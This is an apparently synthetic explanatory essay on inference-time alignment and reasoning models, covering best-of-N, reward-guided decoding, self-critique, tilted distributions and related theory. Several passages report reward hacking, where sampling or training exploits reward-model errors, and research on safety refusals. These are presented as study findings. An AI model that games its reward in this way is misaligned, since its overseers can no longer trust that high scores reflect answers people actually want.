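# Whether the test-time compute of reasoning models absorbed academic inference-time alignment

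## Two ways to spend computation on an answer, and what it would mean for one to absorb the other

Inference-time alignment means making a language model's outputs fit human preferences or safety rules as the model generates them, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). From about 2020, academic researchers developed methods that sampled several answers and kept the best, used a second model to steer the choice of each word, or prompted the model to criticise its own draft. These methods all use extra test-time compute, the computation used to answer a single query. From late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers used test-time compute in another way, by training models through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Most leading models were soon reasoning models of this kind. Whether they absorbed the older methods or only drew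 attention away from them depends a good deal on what "absorbed" means.

### Sampling, scoring and training

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on all the text so far. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

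$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Because sampling is random, the same prompt can yield a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next. Plain sampling also never revises a token, so later tokens can only build on it or contradict it. A model trained only on web text continues a prompt without really answering it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows one such model completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then drifting into text about a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

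Much of what people want from an answer has no checkable definition, but people can compare two answers. A reward model turns those comparisons into a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, use a pair of replies to a question about who the South African president is. One reply was just "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human rater preferred it. To build a reward model, developers collect thousands of such pairs, take a language model, swap its output layer for one that emits a single number $r$, and fit the numbers to the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

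$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 1 between two scores means a rater should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The scores can also be wrong. The reward model trained in *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) on a standard set of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements agreed with the human label on 74.58% of validation pairs.

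Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to change the generating model. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers and train a reward model on comparisons. Then the model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

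where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that price, training tends to find text that scores well and reads badly, which is reward over-optimisation. Once training ends, the reward model can go: an ordinary sample is now likely to be one that people prefer.

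Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It works on the preference pairs directly. For each pair, it compares how much more probable the chosen answer $y_c$ has become since the frozen copy with how much more probable the rejected answer $y_r$ has become, and training widens the gap between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

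As Lambert stresses, a model trained with DPO still learns a reward, but implicitly, in the ratio of its own probabilities to those of the original model. RLHF and DPO are both training-time alignment methods, so nearly all of their computation happens before anyone uses the model.

### Aligning a frozen model

That cost was the main argument for leaving the weights unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may have to repeat the training for each application, user population and change in safety requirements. A method that works on a frozen model needs only a new scoring signal or prompt.

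Best-of-N is the simplest method. The model generates N complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose someone writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The model drafts four replies, the reward model gives them 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the user sees only the 0.7 reply. This takes N generations and N scorings. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found that, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, the best number of samples cannot be determined from the scores alone. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the method as widely used but open to reward hacking, since a larger pool is also more likely to contain an answer that exploits a mistake in the reward model.

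Reward-guided decoding steps in earlier, while the response is still growing. In the version of Khanov and colleagues, the software takes the $k$ most probable next tokens, tries each one at the end of the text so far, and computes

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v])$$

which adds the language model's own score for the token $v$ to a weighted reward for the text that would result. The highest total wins, and the procedure starts again for the next token. One of their examples concerns a light show. Ordinary decoding asked over and over how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect; with the reward term, the same model proposed types of lights, power strips and a test run. They used $k = 10$ and responses of up to 128 tokens, which means as many as 1,280 calls to the reward model for one short reply. There is also a theoretical difficulty. To know how good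 a token is, one would have to average over everything that might follow it, and Chittepu and colleagues note that this is intractable, so all decoders of this kind approximate.

Prompted self-critique does not need a reward model. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model to write a draft, comment on it and revise it, for at most four rounds, with a different prompt for each role. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model replies that it is a great way to socialise and stay active. The model then criticises this reply for containing nothing about table tennis, and revises it to discuss reflexes and hand-eye coordination and ask whether the user has played before. The generating model judges its own output, whereas best-of-N and reward-guided decoding use external selection, in which something outside the model does the scoring.

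### What a reasoning model does differently

A reasoning model generates its chain of thought token by token, the same way it generates its response. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes the sequence as the user's prompt, then a chain of thought between special markers, then the response. No outside scorer evaluates the text while the model answers, and no script controls when it drafts or revises. Any checking or backtracking is more text in the same stream. The model cannot delete a wrong step, but it can write that the step was wrong and try another.

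*DeepSeek-R1*, the report of the Chinese company DeepSeek on its first reasoning models, gives an unusually full account of where this behaviour comes from. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format. Nobody showed the model worked examples of reasoning. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, a program checked them, and each attempt received an advantage

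$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. Over the run, accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew longer. In one transcript, the model works on an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "wait" several times, and goes back to the original equation to check its steps.

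*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, traces three ideas central to reinforcement learning for reasoning back to earlier work on prompting and verifiers: generating several candidates, evaluating them with an external signal, and raising the probability of the reasoning that succeeded. Best-of-N does the first two for every query without updating the model, whereas R1-Zero did them during training and kept the result in its weights. This is the best reason to suspect absorption, but it concerns how the model learned and leaves open what the model does when it answers.

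### Correct answers and preferred answers

R1-Zero's reward depended on a program that could check whether an answer was correct. Lambert compares two prompts, one asking for the sum of the primes below 20 and the other for an explanation of opportunity cost. A one-line program can check whether the first answer is 77 and award 1 or 0. A person, or a model of human judgment, has to judge whether the explanation is clear, complete and helpful. Capability goals, such as a correct proof or code that passes its tests, are of the first kind. An alignment goal is an answer that people prefer or that follows a safety rule. Some tasks combine the two, as when a program must pass its tests and also be safe to run.

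Most of the evidence for reasoning models concerns capability, whereas the older methods were largely meant for alignment, so results on competition mathematics cannot be assumed to carry over. DeepSeek trained for the two goals differently. For mathematics, code and logic, it used rule-based rewards and avoided learned reward models, which had proved open to reward hacking in long training runs. To make the released model helpful and harmless, it did use learned reward models, and much of the model's alignment came from this training. One reward model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs and another on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer made reward hacking more likely.

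By contrast, when Madaan and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to critique and revise its own answers, the preference score for its dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its accuracy on mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

### Four meanings of "absorbed"

The claim that reasoning models absorbed inference-time alignment can mean any of four things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

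1. Goals: learned reasoning delivers the preferred and safe answers that the older methods were for.
2. Operations: somewhere in its text or its hidden states, a reasoning model generates alternatives, evaluates them and drops the worse ones.
3. Use: reasoning models have replaced the older methods in the systems that people actually run.
4. Equal compute: for the same amount of computation, learned reasoning gives better answers.

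Goals are the easiest to test, using preference ratings and counts of harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused. Use can be checked where developers publish records of it. A method can also fall out of use without being worse, for example because it is hard to serve to millions of people.

Operations are much harder to measure. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) reports a common hypothesis that reinforcement learning leads models to internalise search, but adds that the mechanism remains poorly understood. The word "wait" in a transcript is weak evidence of search, because a model can learn to write it without it having any effect. Measurement is possible in principle. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) decoded a model's leading answer at every internal step as it worked on multiple-choice questions. They saw probability spread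 over the candidates and then settle on a favourite, and in 32% of cases the model then backtracked, usually towards the correct answer. Their model reasons entirely in hidden states, so the result shows what evidence of search would look like but does not establish that models which reason in text do the same.

Comparing the two methods at equal compute is difficult. Generating and scoring four replies of 300 tokens each usually takes far less compute than generating one chain of thought of 5,000 tokens, so a comparison of "best-of-4" with "a reasoning model" usually gives the reasoning model much more compute. The comparison also depends on how many queries share the compute used in training. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, which is almost nine minutes of GPU time per query over a million queries, but about half a second over a billion. A university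 group with a few thousand test prompts and a company with a popular product can therefore both calculate this correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

When a reasoning model declines to explain how to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards, it meets the safety goal, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model searched or criticised anything before answering. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple linear classifier on the internal state of four open-weight models at the first token of the chain of thought, before any visible reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, and about 74% of the passages that read like deliberation came when it was already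 nearly fixed. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) similarly describes models that stay safe throughout their reasoning as acting like a "rubber-stamp", without exploring a doubtful reading of the request and recovering from it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues give some reason for caution about treating a chain of thought as search. They sampled five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five responses from each chain. Responses that shared a chain agreed with one another much more than responses that shared only a prompt, so the chain does influence the outcome. But in one small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a chain that opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led consistently to compliance, and one that opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" led consistently to refusal. The influence there came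 from phrasing, which is hardly search. In an OpenAI model that had learned to reason about safety policies, the outcome emerged more gradually on prompts where the chain made the difference, so the pattern may depend on the training.

Deciding early is not a flaw for an obvious request like this one, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. But if the model had settled on refusing at the first token, the several hundred tokens of reasoning that followed used compute without improving safety, and at equal compute the reasoning model does worse than a plain model that refuses in one sentence.

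## Mathematical results: when selecting outputs and training weights aim at the same distribution

The objective that RLHF optimises has a single best solution, a distribution over answers with a simple formula. Training is meant to build that distribution into the model's weights once, while sampling and decoding methods such as best-of-N leave the weights unchanged and are used to approximate it again for every query. To the extent that both succeed, either could replace the other without changing the goal, and the choice between them depends on accuracy and compute.

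### The distribution that RLHF aims at

Fix one prompt, and write $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the probability that the base model gives the answer $y$. By the definition of KL divergence, the RLHF objective for this prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

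$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. If we put this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective, the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel and what remains is

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective has exactly one maximum, at $\pi = \pi^*$.

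Statisticians call $\pi^*$ a tilted distribution. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. If $\beta$ is very large, $\pi^*$ is almost the same as the base model, and if it is very small, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring answers. An answer that the base model never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

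Computing the formula directly is infeasible because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ texts of 100 tokens. RLHF and DPO avoid this sum by adjusting the model's weights on many training prompts, in the hope that the result carries over to new ones. Decoding methods instead start afresh on each prompt. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat RLHF, DPO and controlled decoding as attempts to solve this same optimisation problem.

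### How close best-of-N comes

Best-of-N returns an answer no better than $y$ only if all $N$ draws were no better than $y$. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then, as Beirami and colleagues derive for answers with distinct rewards, the probability that best-of-N returns $y$ is

$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

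Suppose a model has only three possible answers, with base probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$ gives them weights $0.7$, $0.2e \approx 0.54$ and $0.1e^2 \approx 0.74$, which sum to 1.98. Best-of-4 returns the worst answer only if all four samples are that answer, which has probability $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$. It returns the middle answer with probability $0.9^4 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.42$ and the best answer with the remaining probability, about 0.34.

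| | Base model | Tilted, $\beta = 1$ | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with reward 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Answer with reward 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Answer with reward 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Mean reward | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| KL divergence from the base model (nats) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Best-of-4 has the higher mean reward here, but it has also moved further from the base model. A tilted distribution with $\beta$ of about 0.85 moves equally far, 0.47 nats (KL divergence measured with natural logarithms), and reaches a mean reward of 1.15. Best-of-4 has a slightly lower mean reward at that distance because it uses only the ranking of the answers. If the best answer had a reward of 200 instead of 2, best-of-4 would return it just as often.

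For larger problems nobody can list the answers, and researchers have usually relied on a formula for how far best-of-N moves:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This formula gives 0.64 nats for $N = 4$, 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 3.17 for $N = 64$. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which much of the literature had treated as exact, is only an upper bound and can be far from the true value. If a model has two equally likely answers, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the model can never exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however many samples it takes. The bound is close to the true value when each answer is so improbable that $N$ draws hardly ever contain the same one twice, as is generally true of long replies.

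Best-of-N needs many samples to move far from the base model, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Moving 10 nats would take at least 60,000 samples per query, whereas a model trained to move that far needs only one. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N beats a single base-model answer at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, since each of the $N+1$ draws is equally likely to be the best. This limit is 80% for 4 samples, 94% for 16 and 98.5% for 64, so quadrupling the samples from 16 to 64 raises it by only about four points.

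Other samplers target the tilted distribution itself. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) selects one of the $n$ candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. As $n$ grows, the output distribution converges to $\pi^*$, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the remaining divergence is at most $\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)$. With $\beta = 1$, 16 samples bring this bound below 0.02 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bound guarantees a divergence of 0.05 nats only at about 110,000 samples. In a three-answer example from the paper, plain best-of-n falls visibly short of the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence until $n$ reaches about 50, while the soft version stays close to it throughout.

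Faria and Smith, in *Sample, Don't Search*, target the same distribution with QAlign, which uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that generates each sample from the previous one so that, in the long run, the samples follow a chosen distribution. More computation brings QAlign closer to $\pi^*$ for a given prompt, whereas more computation in best-of-N keeps selecting for higher scores. With a reward model trained on a public preference dataset, QAlign outperformed both best-of-N and DPO on a range of benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness. The distribution it converges to still depends on the reward model, so systematic errors in the scores carry over into the answers.

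### Scoring text that is not finished

Best-of-N scores only complete answers, which is inefficient when an answer consists of many separate choices. Suppose a reply involves ten independent choices and the model gets each right half the time. On average, one reply in 1,024 gets all ten right, so best-of-4 finds such a reply about 0.4% of the time. Drawing four options at every choice, and keeping a right one if there is one, takes about as many generated tokens and succeeds 52% of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* similarly finds that selecting among whole blocks becomes inefficient as the blocks get longer, using a simplified model in which the reward is an average over independent symbols. However, selecting at each choice requires a scorer that can recognise a good choice while the reply is still incomplete.

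The tilted distribution determines what the score for an incomplete text should be. If we add up the tilted probabilities of all the complete answers that begin in a given way, the probability of the next token $v$ comes out as

$$\pi^*(v \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \,\middle|\, x_{<t}, v\right]$$

where the expectation runs over all the ways in which the base model might finish the text. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *$Q\sharp$*, express this as a value for each possible next step,

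$$Q^*(x_{<t}, v) = \beta\,\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \,\middle|\, x_{<t}, v\right]$$

a result they credit to earlier work. A decoder that knew $Q^*$ could sample from $\pi^*$ token by token, with no wasted drafts. No practical decoder knows it, and the methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

In a small example, the base model is equally likely to start with opening A or opening B. After A, it gets a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. After B, it always gets 1. Both openings have a mean reward of 1, but for $\beta = 1$ the exact value of A is $\log\frac{1+e^2}{2} \approx 1.43$, against 1 for B, and A has a probability of about 61% under the tilted distribution. A is worth more because the decoder can still steer towards the answer with reward 2 later on.

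ARGS, the token-by-token method of Khanov and colleagues, scores the text so far with a reward model trained on complete answers, instead of estimating a value. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained this way can fit the preference data perfectly and still give a prefix any score. In the paper's extreme case, the model gives zero to every prefix and the full reward only to the finished answer, so decoding with it is unguided until the last token. The theorem shows only that this can happen. A real reward model may well have learned something useful about prefixes, and Khanov and colleagues measured gains with theirs.

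Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train on prefixes. If people preferred one reply to another, then every prefix of the first reply counts as preferred to the corresponding prefix of the second. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores reflects how likely the first prefix is to grow into the preferred reply. This makes the scores meaningful, but Rashid and colleagues also show that the resulting next-token probabilities do not match any single RLHF-trained model, because they are proportional to a ratio of two different RLHF solutions, one for texts of length $i$ and one for texts of length $i-1$.

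*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of a prefix as the mean reward of the base model's completions of it. It trains a separate "prefix scorer" to predict this value in one of two ways. The first samples many completions from the base model and trains the scorer to predict the final reward from every point in each text. The second trains the scorer to make a prefix's value equal the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and works on texts collected earlier. The decoder then multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the predicted value after adding that token and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

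In the example, this treats A and B as equals. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against divergence one token at a time. They note that this is more restrictive than the objective of RLHF and DPO, which concerns whole answers. Zhou and colleagues add that in some simple problems, guidance by the mean provably fails to maximise reward or to stay close to the base model. Their method trains a model to predict the whole distribution of final rewards, from which one can calculate $Q^*$ for any $\beta$ without retraining. It also collects new training texts with the guided decoder, because a scorer trained only on the base model's texts may be inaccurate on those it helps to produce. In their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter scorer guided a 70-billion-parameter model.

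*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by its best possible completion instead of the mean, so A would score 2 and B would score 1. The exact value, $Q^*$, approaches the mean for large $\beta$ and the maximum for small $\beta$. A decoder that uses the mean therefore undervalues openings with uncertain outcomes unless $\beta$ is large, and one that uses the maximum overvalues them unless $\beta$ is small.

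Mudgal and colleagues also tested a compromise between guiding tokens and selecting whole answers. The base model drafts $K$ continuations of a few tokens each, the one with the highest prefix score is kept, and the process repeats. This method reached the same reward as best-of-K with up to ten times fewer samples, and it can show the user the first words before the reply is complete. It does not solve the RLHF objective exactly either.

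### Coverage and reward error

The results so far treat the reward as correct. In practice the reward model makes mistakes, and the base model may hardly ever produce a good answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, made both problems quantitative. They write $r^*$ for the true reward, which no algorithm can see, and $\hat r$ for the reward model's estimate, whose average error is

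$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big]$$

They measure success by regret, the gap in true expected reward between the method and some good policy $\pi_{\mathrm{good}}$ that one would like to match. The second ingredient is coverage:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{good}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{good}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A high $C$ means poor coverage. For example, if the good policy always gives one ideal answer and the base model gives that answer once in a hundred tries, then $C = 100$.

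Their first theorem shows that for any algorithm that samples from the base model and queries the reward model, there is a problem on which its regret is at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, this minimum is 0.125. Drawing more samples does not lower it, because the regret comes from uncertainty about the true reward of outputs that the base model rarely produces.

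For best-of-N, if we leave out constants and logarithms and keep rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

As the number of samples $N$ increases, the first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows. For example, the base model might give a particular worthless answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model might mistakenly give it full marks. This mistake barely affects the reward model's average error, but the chance that the answer appears in the pool rises from 0.4% with 4 samples to 63% with 1,000. When it does appear, no other answer can outscore it. This is called reward over-optimisation, and $N$ determines how much optimisation pressure is applied.

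The best $N$ balances the two terms, but Huang and colleagues show that even then best-of-N can be worse than necessary. On some problems with good coverage, no choice of $N$ brings its regret below roughly $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the general limit is proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The problem is that $N$ determines both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the reward model.

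Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these. It replaces the KL penalty with the $\chi^2$-divergence, which punishes large probability ratios more severely, and the optimal distribution becomes

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

An answer's weight now grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, rather than exponentially, as in the tilted distribution. The algorithm draws $N$ answers to estimate $\lambda$, then accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, this matches the general limit up to a constant, and that for a fixed $\beta$ the guarantee holds however large $N$ becomes. Imitating the KL-tilted distribution by the same accept-or-reject procedure requires on the order of $e^{1/\beta}$ samples, or about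 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, while the pessimistic version needs on the order of $1/\beta$, which is 10 before logarithmic factors.

The experiments show the harm from best-of-N more clearly than the benefit of the pessimistic algorithm. Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, on the GSM8K school maths problems with 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favoured the pessimistic algorithm, which used its best $\beta$ while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 samples. Huang and colleagues point out that best-of-N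 should do well when answers are simply right or wrong, as they were here, because its coverage requirement is then no stricter than that of the pessimistic algorithm.

Sriraman and Block reached a more favourable verdict on best-of-N by measuring success differently. (Block is an author of both papers.) They argue that expected reward is an artificial measure for dialogue or creative writing, where nobody observes a numerical true reward. They argue for using win rate instead, which is how often people would prefer the method's answer to one from the base model. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, roughly the share of pairs of base-model answers that it ranks in the wrong order. Doubling all the reward model's scores would change the squared error that Huang and colleagues use, but not $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ or the answer that best-of-N returns.

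On these terms, well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its loss in win rate is at most about $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ plus a term for poor coverage, and Sriraman and Block prove that no other method based on sampling and scoring can do substantially better in general. The earlier pessimistic result relied on problems in which a few rare answers have a very high true reward. Missing those answers greatly lowers expected reward but barely changes win rate, because each comparison counts once, whatever the margin. Sriraman and Block also construct problems in which InferenceTimePessimism does worse on win rate than their own method by an arbitrarily large factor.

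Too large an $N$ still does damage, since $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ keeps growing. The proposed fix is to return a random answer from the top $1/M$ of the pool instead of the top answer. With $M = 16$, a pool of 16 gives ordinary best-of-16, and a pool of 1,600 gives a random pick from the top 100. The pressure on the reward model then depends only on $M$, so drawing more samples no longer weakens the guarantee.

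Whether best-of-N is optimal depends on the goal. For helpfulness and style, win rate seems the more sensible measure, since the training data are comparisons. I would be more careful with win rate for safety, because a slightly clumsy reply and a dangerous one each count as a single loss. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in expected reward.

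The bounds are also more useful for understanding the structure of the problem than for estimating actual losses. The reward model of Khanov and colleagues disagreed with the human label on about a quarter of validation pairs. Some of that disagreement is label noise, but if $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ were 0.25, $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ would reach 1 at $N = 4$. Since a loss in win rate cannot exceed 1, the bound would guarantee nothing for a pool of that size, even though such a pool often helps in practice.

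Both papers start from a reward model with a given error. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when one can learn the reward from labelled examples and then select well on new prompts. They assume that every answer is either good or bad and that the base model gives a good one with probability at least $\gamma$. A pool of $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ answers then contains a good one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a probability of 99%, this is 47 answers if $\gamma = 0.1$ and about 4,600 if $\gamma = 0.001$.

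A learner must also recognise the good answer. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for any desired accuracy, a finite amount of data is enough to learn this in all cases exactly when the set of possible reward functions has a finite "alignment dimension". This is the largest number of answer pairs for which every combination of winners is consistent with some reward function in the set. Their learner runs a tournament of pairwise comparisons between answers. The theorem covers only what is possible in principle, and it assumes that the true reward function is in the set.

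### Training a model to give the selected answer

If best-of-N produces a better distribution of answers, one can train the model to produce that distribution directly. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, do this, and their derivation makes the link with RLHF exact. When repeated answers are very unlikely, the best-of-N probability of $y$ is approximately

$$\pi_N(y) \approx N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,F(y)^{N-1} = N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(N-1)\log F(y)}$$

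This has the form of the tilted distribution, with $\log F(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Sessa and colleagues give the correction for repeated answers that makes the identity exact. Best-of-N therefore solves an RLHF problem whose reward is the logarithm of an answer's rank among the base model's answers. Best-of-4 corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$, and best-of-16 to $\beta = 1/15$. An answer at the bottom 1% mark has a reward of −4.6, a median answer −0.7, and one at the top 1% mark −0.01, so the method penalizes bad answers much more strongly than it rewards excellent ones.

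BOND estimates an answer's rank by sampling several answers to the same prompt from the reference model, 16 in one experiment, and counting how many score no higher. It then combines two kinds of update. Fine-tuning on answers that best-of-N selected teaches the model to cover all of them, while reinforcement learning with the rank-based reward concentrates it on the most likely ones. In a summarisation experiment, the combination came close to the best-of-N distribution by both measures of divergence, whereas either update alone did poorly on one of them.

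Large values of $N$ would make this very compute-intensive, but best-of-2 applied to the output of best-of-2 is the same as best-of-4. BOND therefore imitates best-of-2, then repeats the process from the improved model. Ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, with only one sample needed per query. Sessa and colleagues applied BOND to Google's Gemma models and achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than with standard RLHF algorithms. BOND does not itself correct a faulty reward model, and they warn that too large an $N$ eventually leads to over-optimisation here as well.

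BOND makes selection unnecessary at answer time. One can also assume that selection will continue and train the model for it. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, start from the observation that ordinary RLHF improves the average single answer, while a user of best-of-4 sees only the best of four. They prove that for any fixed procedure applied after sampling, the best model to feed into it is again the solution of an RLHF problem, with a transformed reward. The exact transformation depends on the solution itself and is too expensive to compute for real models, so they approximate it in three steps:

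1. Replace each raw score with the share of the base model's answers that it beats, estimated from 100 samples per prompt. Call this $u$.
2. Apply a function suited to the procedure. For best-of-4, $e^{10u}$ works well, because it rewards the occasional excellent answer.
3. Run ordinary RLHF with the result.

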